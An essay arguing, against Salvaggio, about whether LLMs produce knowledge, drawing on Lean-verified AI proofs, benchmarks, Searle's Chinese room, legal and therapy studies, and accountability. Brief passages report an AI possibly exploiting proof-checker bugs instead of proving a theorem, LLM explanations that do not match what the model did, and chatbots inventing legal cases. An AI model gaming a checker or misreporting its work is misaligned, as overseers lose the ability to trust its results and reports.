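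The October results involved much less guidance. A prompt that states an open problem cannot contain the solution, because nobody knows it. A proof can be new knowledge even though the theorem already follows from the axioms, since otherwise Euclid produced no new knowledge. The models learned existing mathematics from people, but that doesn't make their results rearrangements of the prompt.

### Why a checked proof doesn't need a sympathetic reader

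Salvaggio thinks readers supply much of the knowledge they find in an LLM's text, as horoscope readers do when they interpret a vague sentence to fit their week. Alpöge published his proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs, so a program can check it without relying on a reader's interpretation.

Suppose someone wants to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even. An even number is twice some whole number, so we can call the two numbers 2m and 2n. The proof has to give a whole number whose double is 2m + 2n. If it gives m + n, the checker confirms that 2(m + n) = 2m + 2n and accepts the step. If it gives m × n, the checker rejects the step, even if the explanation is persuasive and a kind reader might assume the author meant to write a plus sign. Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, calls such a check far more stringent than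 asking another LLM whether the argument looks convincing.

The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes what people did with Alpöge's 17 million lines of code:

1. They started from a formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, which experts had already vetted.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and obtained the same raw proof.
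3. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly the statement in Mathlib.
4. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the raw proof.

The proof checkers could also have bugs. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that AI systems became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, and that people began to worry that an AI might exploit one instead of proving the theorem. He responded by writing a checker that comes with a formal proof of its own reliability, and this checker was one of those that accepted the Riemann proof.

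Human experts still have to make one judgment, which is whether the formal statement means what mathematicians intend. If someone defined "prime" so that no number counted as prime, many theorems about primes would become easy and worthless. To check the statement, experts read a short text that people wrote beforehand, so they don't have to interpret anything Claude wrote.

The check also covers only the formal proof. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen argue that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not match the written one. If so, the theorem is secure, but the check does not show that the written proof is correct.

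Salvaggio accepts that a machine that writes working code "is functional for coding tasks," and a Lean proof is code, so his concession already covers most of this. He may still be right that readers supply the knowledge when a model offers consolation or writes an essay on police violence, since nothing can check those the way Lean checks a proof.

### Old techniques and new ideas

People had tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis since 1859, so it can't be dismissed as merely obscure, as some Erdős problems have been. Williams (2026) notes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

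It is harder to say whether the proof only recombines existing techniques. In a March interview quoted by Williams, Tao said that mathematicians prize such problems partly because solving them should require either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. According to Torres, the number theorist Filippo Nuccio thinks the proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, which sounds more like a new connection than a new type of mathematics. But if finding connections that specialists had missed for generations counts as recombination, so does much of the best human mathematics.

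Some of the other results seem to contain new constructions. One of OpenAI's October manuscripts proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimization problems are hard to solve even approximately. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes text messages from his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years. She wrote that the manuscript "invents a completely new bizarre code" (a way of encoding information) and called it "alien craziness." The Cambridge researcher Tom Gur said that the work on VP ≠ VNP goes far beyond the techniques mathematicians previously had, according to the Chinese newspaper article *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026).

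Moshkovitz also found the manuscript horribly written, with irrelevant citations and claims scattered all over the paper. Salvaggio attributes the appearance of knowledge to fluent text and readers who give it too much credit. This manuscript was barely readable and exasperated Moshkovitz, yet its proof has a Lean certificate.

### Physics problems with mistakes in the answer key

In *TheoPhysEval* (October 2026), Chandra and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. Each had a definite answer and was of a kind that typically takes a world expert up to about a day. The model got 49 right, at an average cost of less than three dollars.

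Graders at first marked several of the model's correct answers wrong because the human solutions contained errors. This is good evidence against both halves of Salvaggio's claim. The model could not have copied those answers from the official solutions, and the graders were not reading knowledge into its output, since they first rejected it. But the physicists had chosen the problems and stated them precisely, which is often a large part of research.

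### Work without an answer key

The models do much worse when nobody has defined a right answer. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional, as judged by evaluators. Anthropic reported in November that Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3 percent of the projects. The best agent managed only 2.5 percent when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, so progress has been fast, but the newer model still fails on most projects.

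Freelance projects rarely aim at new knowledge. The research group Epoch AI came closer to testing for it in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), which used tasks from Epoch's own work. None of six recent models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. In research, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

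These faults support Salvaggio's argument better than his description of shuffled text does. He defines intelligence by the ability to produce and resolve doubt, and a researcher who settles for a first attempt, then prefers it to a colleague's better one, doesn't doubt enough. But later models may not have these faults. By Epoch's grading, Claude Fable 5.2 already averaged 82 percent, compared with 65 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra.

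A likely reason for the contrast with mathematics is that developers can reward a model much more easily for a valid proof than for noticing which of ten findings matters. Williams suggests that AI might solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about dangerous AI, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to work for "anything you can definitely test." Both could be right, because a wedding plan is hard to test in advance.

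### A proof that nobody understands

Salvaggio's best reply comes from mathematicians. In September 2026, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems but objected to companies using famous ones as benchmarks. They said that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding.

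The Riemann proof, which came two months later, is an extreme case of what worried them. Alpöge tried to turn it into ordinary mathematical prose and got more than 250,000 pages of what he called an "unreadable travesty of slop" (Romero, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, 2026). The computer scientist Scott Aaronson made fun of the parrot objection in the title of his blog post, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), but even he expects distilling the ideas to take years, according to Torres.

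If the knowledge that matters in mathematics is knowing why a theorem is true, Salvaggio can say that the Riemann proof has so far produced little of it. People will have to work out the ideas, and the new knowledge will be indirect in his sense because it will depend on how they interpret the output.

But knowing that something is true is also knowledge, and people can use it at once. Schoenfeld's limit on the error in counting primes was conditional on the Riemann hypothesis for fifty years. It is now a theorem, and a mathematician can rely on it for numbers far too large to check by counting, without understanding Alpöge's code. Mathematicians have written hundreds of papers and books on what follows from the hypothesis, and they can use all of those results before anyone explains the proof.

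### Discovery without understanding

The evidence refutes the claim that an LLM can only rearrange its user's prompt, but not the claim that it understands nothing. A process can discover things without understanding them, as evolution did when it produced the eye.

A reliable checker makes it easier to produce new knowledge with a language model. Suppose each of a program's attempts at a proof has a one in a thousand chance of succeeding, independent of the others. After 5,000 attempts, the chance of at least one valid proof is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.3 percent, and the checker will identify it. Chaudhuri found that a basic agent that alternated between an LLM's attempts and Lean's checks could repeat the successes on the Erdős problems, though it cost more on the hardest ones.

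An LLM could not find a long proof by blind guessing alone. A proof with 50 steps and ten options at each step has 10⁵⁰ possible versions, far too many to try. The LLM must therefore be good at judging which steps are promising, which is a large part of what we admire in a mathematician. Whether this judgment counts as understanding depends on whether understanding requires more than performance.

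The discoveries have not ended the debate, although Chen and colleagues thought revolutionary ones would, and there are reasonable grounds for continuing it. These discoveries are concentrated in mathematics and closely related fields, while general intelligence also requires breadth. Mathematicians had long expected the Riemann hypothesis to be true, so anything revolutionary about the proof will lie in its methods, which few people can yet assess. The discoveries make it more plausible that an LLM can be generally intelligent, but they were made by models that did not exist when Chen and colleagues wrote, so they can't show that the models of February 2026 already were.

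## When acting as if one knows is enough

Once a program has checked a proof, mathematicians can rely on it even if nobody understands it. Salvaggio's as-if claim raises the question of where else people can rely on a machine in this way. Suppose an LLM answers a telephone line for tenants and gives correct legal advice for years, even on questions nobody expected. Salvaggio would still say only that it behaves as if it knows the law.

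Salvaggio means that the LLM would lack knowledge even if it answered every possible question correctly. More tests would help if he meant only that the LLM might get the next unusual case wrong.

### Searle's Chinese room

The best-known argument for the stronger view comes from Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*. John Searle, a philosopher at Berkeley, was responding to work at Yale on programs that answered questions about short stories. In one of his examples, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. Did he eat it? The story doesn't say, but a program with stored information about restaurants could answer that he didn't. Supporters said that such a program literally understood the story. Searle tested this by imagining that he did the program's work by hand:

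1. He is locked in a room and knows no Chinese. He can tell Chinese characters apart only by their shapes.
2. People outside give him three batches of Chinese writing, with rules in English for matching characters in one batch to characters in another.
3. The rules also tell him which characters to send back.
4. Unknown to him, the batches are background information, a story and questions about it. The people outside call the rules a program and the characters he sends back answers.
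5. The rules become so good that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's.

The people outside also send him stories in English, and he answers questions about those equally well. He understands the English stories but not a word of the Chinese ones. Since he did everything a computer running the program would do, he concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding.

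The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* puts the argument in two premises. If the view Searle opposes is true, there is a program that makes anything running it understand Chinese. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese, so the view is false.

### The systems reply and the robot reply

The most common answer, the systems reply, is that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the stored characters and his notes, and that the whole system understands Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle replies that the man could memorize everything and work outdoors. He would then be the whole system but still wouldn't know that a certain character means "hamburger".

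A rejoinder by the philosopher David Cole, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, weakens this answer. Cole imagines someone asking the room in Chinese how tall it is or what it had for breakfast. The replies wouldn't describe Searle's height or breakfast, or express his opinions. If anyone understands the conversation, it is someone other than Searle, so his own ignorance of Chinese doesn't settle whether anyone there understands it. Searle objects that this assumes what it should prove. He is right that the rejoinder doesn't show that anything in the room understands Chinese, but he needed to show that nothing does.

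The example also relies on us picturing a man shuffling cards at an ordinary speed. Suppose an LLM uses a trillion weights to compute each token, with one multiplication and one addition per weight. A man doing one operation a second would need more than 60,000 years to produce a single token. We can't reliably judge by intuition what such a process could or couldn't understand.

According to the robot reply, a computer could understand words if it had a body with cameras and limbs. Searle answers that even if some of the characters he receives came from a camera, and some that he sends out moved a robot's legs, he would still only be matching shapes. He adds that anyone who makes this reply concedes that manipulating symbols isn't enough for understanding.

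In *Minds, Machines and Searle*, Harnad (1989) accepts the argument against pure symbol manipulation but thinks it need not apply to a robot. A simulated airplane doesn't fly, but engineers can use what they learn from the simulation to build a real one. A computer could replace the part of a heating system that controls when the furnace turns on, but not the thermometer or the furnace. Harnad thinks that symbols may get their meaning from sensing and acting, which a rulebook alone can't do. Current LLMs that process images and operate software fall somewhere between Searle's room and Harnad's robot.

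### How close Salvaggio comes to Searle

Salvaggio's phrase "syntactic shuffling" could describe Searle's room. Syntax is the form and order of symbols, and semantics is their meaning. Searle says programs have only syntax, and any meaning in a computer's output is in the minds of "those who send in the input and those who interpret the output." Salvaggio calls the human the first and last node in the network, and says machine text resembles language "rather than using it."

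Searle also discusses the point Chen and colleagues rely on, that we know only from other people's behavior that they understand. He answers that the question is what we attribute to people when we say they understand, not how we know that they do. He grants that we would be right to attribute a mind to a robot that behaved just like us if we knew nothing else about it, but says we should stop once we learned that a formal program explained its behavior. Maudlin and Vannacci make much the same argument about LLMs.

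The *Nature* commentary should have addressed Searle, as Ali Hasan said at Daily Nous, but it doesn't have to refute him to defend its evidence. Searle's argument applies to any program, however it works inside, so finding that an LLM uses an intermediate step for Texas would not change his mind. His argument also gives people outside the room no reason to distrust the room's answers about hamburgers, since he assumes they are as good as a native speaker's.

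Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) reach a similar conclusion by a different argument in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They say that words have literal meaning only if certain kinds of intentions lie behind them, and that LLMs cannot plausibly have those intentions. Even if they are right, a tenant who reads "your landlord must give you two months' notice" from an LLM can learn something true, just as a sailor can learn the wind's direction from a weather vane.

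### Dennett and the case for taking the words literally

Dennett's intentional stance, the strategy of treating a thing as if it had beliefs, can also support a theory of what belief is. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), Dennett examined systems whose behavior people can explain and predict by attributing beliefs to them. In an early passage quoted in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), he treats the choice to do so as practical, made "without reference to whether the object *really* has beliefs." He later argued that any system whose behavior this strategy predicts well is a believer in the fullest sense. On that view, no further fact could distinguish the advice line from a machine that really believed what it said about the law.

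This is a demanding standard. If we treat the LLM as knowing that a court has overruled an old decision, we should expect it to stop relying on that decision in its letters, its advice about whether to settle, and arguments that depend on the decision indirectly. If it says the decision no longer applies and then relies on it on the next page, the strategy has failed. Searle would object that the standard is too easy to meet, because we can also predict a thermostat's behavior by saying it believes the room is cold. Defenders can answer that we predict the thermostat just as well without mentioning beliefs. They have more trouble with Block's look-up table, which they would have to count as a believer.

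Cappelen and Dever (2025) go even further in *Going Whole Hog*, arguing without relying on Dennett's theory that ChatGPT has a mind much like ours. They take it as a plain observation that ChatGPT understands and answers questions. They then reason that anything that reliably answers questions about a subject knows things about it, and that anything that knows things also believes them. Answering is also an action, they argue, and actions involve intentions, which involve goals.

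Cappelen and Dever argue that people mean it literally when they say ChatGPT understood them, because people tend to stand by such claims when challenged. Someone who says that a refrigerator is angry will admit, if asked, that they only mean the ice machine is broken. But someone who says that ChatGPT found an error in a program will usually insist that it did, and point to the line. People can also say that Simon and ChatGPT both answered the question. "Answered" is literal for Simon, which suggests that it is literal for ChatGPT too.

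Cappelen and Dever also reject the idea that users are only pretending, a view they attribute to Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*. On this view, a chatbot's text works like a leaf that serves as a teacup in a children's game. When the text "Madrid is the capital of Spain" appears, users pretend that someone has told them so. Cappelen and Dever point out that children know they are pretending, get tired of it and can change the rules. If one child's stick breaks in a sword fight, the children can decide whether the sword has broken too. Chatbot users don't make such choices, and they take the same text the same way every time.

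This is a good argument that users aren't pretending, but it doesn't show that they're right. People who believed the sun went around the earth weren't pretending either, and would have stood by what they said. Salvaggio complains that users sincerely believe something false, so evidence of their sincerity supports part of his case.

Cappelen and Dever think that billions of conversations with chatbots count for far more than philosophers' reactions to the strange Chinese room thought experiment. They are right to distrust the thought experiment, but the conversations are not independent evidence, because if training on human text makes an LLM seem to understand, it will seem that way to almost everyone.

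Other philosophers take positions in between. Goldstein and Levinstein criticize several arguments against attributing beliefs and desires to LLMs, but say the evidence is not decisive. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers describes LLMs as having "quasi-beliefs". This term lets people discuss what a system behaves as if it believes without first deciding whether it has real beliefs. The term is close to Salvaggio's "as if", but Chalmers doesn't use it to deny that the beliefs are real.

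### An earlier case for caution

Murray Shanahan, a researcher at Imperial College London, recommended more careful language before Salvaggio did. In December 2022, he warned in *Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) that words such as "knows", "believes" and "thinks" make LLMs seem more human than they are. In his example, Alice asks her friend Bob which country lies south of Rwanda, then asks a chatbot. Both say Burundi. Bob knows that Alice is asking and wants to inform her, and he could check a map or argue with her about it. The model at the center of a simple chatbot only predicts which words are likely to come next.

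Shanahan accepts the everyday use of words like "thinks" for machines. We say that a watch thinks it is still summer time, and this does no harm because nobody treats the watch as if it had a mind. He also leaves open the possibility that a system based on an LLM could have beliefs. He distinguishes the bare model from the whole system around it, and thinks the concept of belief applies better when the system can use tools, process images or act through a robot.

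This makes Shanahan's caution easier to update than Salvaggio's. Many systems in 2026 can look up a map, run a calculation and correct an earlier answer, so they have some of what he found missing in the simple chatbot. They still don't share a life with Alice, as Bob does. How much that matters depends on what she wants, and if she only wants the name of a country, the chatbot and the map are enough.

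*Turing cycles* similarly objects more to the *Nature* commentary's question than to its argument. For someone deciding whether to use an LLM, asking what the task requires is more useful than asking whether the machine is intelligent.

### Code that runs

Salvaggio concedes that his distinction matters little for code, which either runs or doesn't. We can learn how much to trust a machine's code by testing it. Suppose a programmer tries a tax calculator on 300 returns, chosen at random from those it will process, and every result is correct. If the program failed on 1 percent of returns, the chance of 300 correct results would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. The programmer can therefore be fairly confident that it fails on fewer than 1 percent.

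This calculation doesn't depend on who or what wrote the program, so it works equally well for a person's code and a machine's, with the same limits. The returns tested have to resemble the ones the program will process later, and someone has to know the correct results. Random tests are also unlikely to find a flaw that an attacker would look for. An author who understands the program can help with these problems by explaining why it should work in cases that nobody tested. An LLM can also give an explanation, but its explanations don't always match what it did, so the programmer should check them separately.

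Acting as if one knows how to program is enough when people can say what the code should do and test whether it does. It is less useful when they don't yet know what they want, because running a program doesn't show whether it was the right one to write.

### Law beyond the exam

Salvaggio's example of an LLM that passes the bar exam dates to March 2023, when OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had scored around the top 10 percent of test takers on a simulated exam. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024), Eric Martínez noted that this comparison relied on people who took the exam in February, many of whom had failed it the previous July. He estimated that GPT-4 scored at about the 62nd percentile of first-time test takers. Among people who passed, he put it at about the 48th percentile overall and the 15th on the essays.

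The correction matters less now because GPT-4 is an old model. But it shows how a single percentile can mislead, particularly when the model did worst on the essays, the part closest to a lawyer's daily work. Even a perfect score would be little evidence that a model could interview a frightened client or decide when to settle.

In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave GPT-4o an appeal in a war crimes case that other researchers had earlier given to 31 US federal judges. Those researchers had varied whether the defendant seemed sympathetic and whether precedent supported the lower court's decision. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy didn't. The judges showed the opposite pattern, while law students in the same experiment decided more like GPT-4o. Posner and Saran changed the model's instructions to try to make it decide more like the judges, but this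 didn't work.

*Silicon Formalism*, a later experiment by the same researchers, gave GPT-5 a car accident case that 61 federal judges had decided. GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time, and the judges 52 percent of the time.

At Leiter Reports, Brian Leiter attributes these results to models missing the reasons judges leave out of their written opinions. His explanation fits the results, but the experiments didn't test it. Developers also train models to be impartial, which could make the models ignore how sympathetic a defendant is, regardless of what other text they were trained on.

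Whether the judges did better depends on what it means to know the law. GPT-5 behaved more as if it knew the law than the judges did, if that means applying the rules that courts have laid down. But knowing the law can also mean knowing what a court will do, and a lawyer who expected judges to ignore sympathy would give clients bad advice. An LLM might learn to predict judges better from records of their decisions, and lawyers could check its predictions against later rulings.

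Another reader at Leiter Reports suggests asking whether an AI's behavior shows skill. On this view, a skill is more than a habit of succeeding, because a skilled person does one thing to achieve another. A lawyer who asks for a delay to find a witness will drop the request if the witness turns up. People can test an LLM for this flexibility too.

An LLM that only acts as if it knows the law may be good enough for finding relevant cases, as long as someone checks that the cases exist and that the LLM describes them accurately. Deciding a case also requires a judge's authority, which the legal system can review and take away. Neither an exam score nor an inner understanding of law gives anyone that authority, so even a brilliant law professor can't sentence people.

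### A study of police violence

Salvaggio asks how "functional" an LLM would have to be before it could write as though a police officer had struck it with a baton. His question combines two tasks, testifying about police violence and studying it. Testimony has to come from a victim, but most people who study police violence have never been beaten by the police. They interview people who have, compare their accounts with medical records and video, and take responsibility for the findings.

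An LLM can help with some of this work. Suppose a researcher has 2,000 written complaints and asks a model to sort them by the kind of force the police used. She then reads 200 at random and finds ten misclassified. The overall error rate is probably between about 2 and 8 percent, and she can decide whether that is good enough. If the errors are mostly in complaints written in broken English, the sorting is unfair to the people who wrote them, which the overall rate doesn't show.

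But if the model writes "he hit me from behind" and no one was hit, the sentence is false testimony, however realistic it sounds. More intelligence wouldn't help, because even a very intelligent person can't be a witness to an event she didn't see. Salvaggio's example therefore shows a limit on what an LLM can contribute, whether or not the LLM thinks.

Cappelen and Dever argue that an LLM can use "Paris" to talk about Paris because its words come from people who had contact with the city, just as the two philosophers can talk about mountains they have never visited. They may be right, but being able to talk about the mountains doesn't make them eyewitnesses to an avalanche there. Readers of a study also need someone who can say where each account came from, protect the people who gave it and correct mistakes. The researcher can do this with or without an LLM's help, as long as she keeps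 the original accounts.

### Comfort from a chatbot

Consolation seems harder to test than code, but researchers can measure some of its effects. In a trial published in 2025, Michael Heinz and colleagues gave 106 adults four weeks' access to Therabot, a chatbot designed for therapy, and put 104 others on a waiting list. All 210 had symptoms of depression or anxiety, or a high risk of an eating disorder. Among participants with depression, depression scores fell by about 6.1 points for Therabot users and 2.6 points for those on the waiting list.

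This is a substantial benefit, but the study compared the chatbot with waiting for treatment, not with a human therapist, and people who know they are getting treatment may improve for that reason alone. Staff also monitored the conversations and could step in. The result supports using a carefully designed chatbot under supervision, but it is much weaker evidence that a general-purpose chatbot would help a lonely person.

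Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues studied ordinary chatbot use in a four-week experiment in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT. The researchers randomly assigned people to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation. Voice seemed at first to help with loneliness more than text did, but the advantage shrank among heavy users. People who used the chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier, to depend on it more and to socialize less.

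The researchers didn't assign people to heavy or light use, so loneliness may have led to heavier chatbot use as well as resulted from it. Other experiments found short-term benefits. Julian De Freitas and colleagues reported in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* that talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person and more than watching videos.

These results fit Salvaggio's scene of a user who feels better while a therapist sees growing isolation. The user and the therapist can both be right, because a person can feel less lonely this evening and still see fewer friends this month. Researchers can measure both outcomes without deciding whether the chatbot understands anyone.

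But some people want someone to care about them, not just relief. Yidan Yin and colleagues found in 2024 that messages written by AI made people feel more heard than messages written by humans, but that people felt less heard once they learned a message came from AI. Acting as if one cares isn't enough for people who want someone to care, even if it works until they find out. Someone who mainly wants to get through a panic attack may reasonably not mind.

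### What the label does to trust

Salvaggio thinks people who hear that a machine is AGI will assume it is aware of what it knows, and so trust it too much. There is some evidence that names affect trust. In two studies with 397 and 622 participants, Markus Langer and colleagues described the same decision-making systems using different terms, such as "algorithms", "artificial intelligence" and "computer programs". The term changed how complex people thought a system was and, in some cases, how much they trusted it.

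A 2025 experiment by Clara Colombatto, Jonathan Birch and Stephen Fleming suggests that Salvaggio may be right about the danger but wrong about its cause. They asked 410 people what mental states an LLM could have, then gave them a decision task in which they could revise their answers after seeing an LLM's advice. People were much more likely to take the advice if they considered the LLM more intelligent, but not if they considered it more conscious. Those who thought it capable of experiences such as emotions tended to take less of its advice.

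Neither study tested the label AGI. If the same pattern holds for that label, the word "intelligence" could increase trust even among people who don't think the machine is self-aware. This would be a problem only if people trusted the machine more than its reliability warrants. Someone who takes more advice from a system that is usually right may be making a good decision.

Chen and colleagues worry about the opposite mistake. According to Johnson, they say some people deny that machines could match human intelligence, and they compare this to what Turing called a "heads in the sand" response. They don't count autonomy as part of intelligence, but they say AI systems' growing autonomy makes responsible design and shared governance urgent. Danks warns of systems that can affect the world dramatically "without being mediated through a human." People who dismiss such systems as word shufflers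 may not prepare for what the systems can do.

This is a fair warning, but it doesn't depend on calling the systems AGI. A regulator can restrict a system that breaks into computer networks without deciding whether it is intelligent. A list of what a system can do, how often it fails and what it can do without permission would address both sides' worries better than either "AGI" or "language engine". Salvaggio asks for clear descriptions of what machines do, and these would have to include abilities that his own description seems to understate.

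### Who answers for the machine

Salvaggio says that acting as if a machine could take part in shared judgment cuts our decisions off from "the anchor of collective discernment." He is partly trying to protect accountability, meaning that someone can be asked for reasons and made to put things right. Accountability doesn't require the machine to have a mind. After Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares, the airline argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia disagreed and ordered the airline to pay. The year before, a judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented.

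Having a mind would not be enough to make a machine accountable either. Even if the airline's chatbot had understood every word, it could not have repaid the passenger or been fired. Companies can pay compensation and change their procedures, although few people think that a company has a mind.

A person whose name is on a decision can usefully answer for it only if she has enough time to look into it, access to the evidence and the power to overrule the machine. An official who has to sign off on 500 benefit decisions in an eight-hour day has less than a minute for each and can do little more than click. When a claimant asks why she refused him, she may have nothing to give him except the machine's own text.
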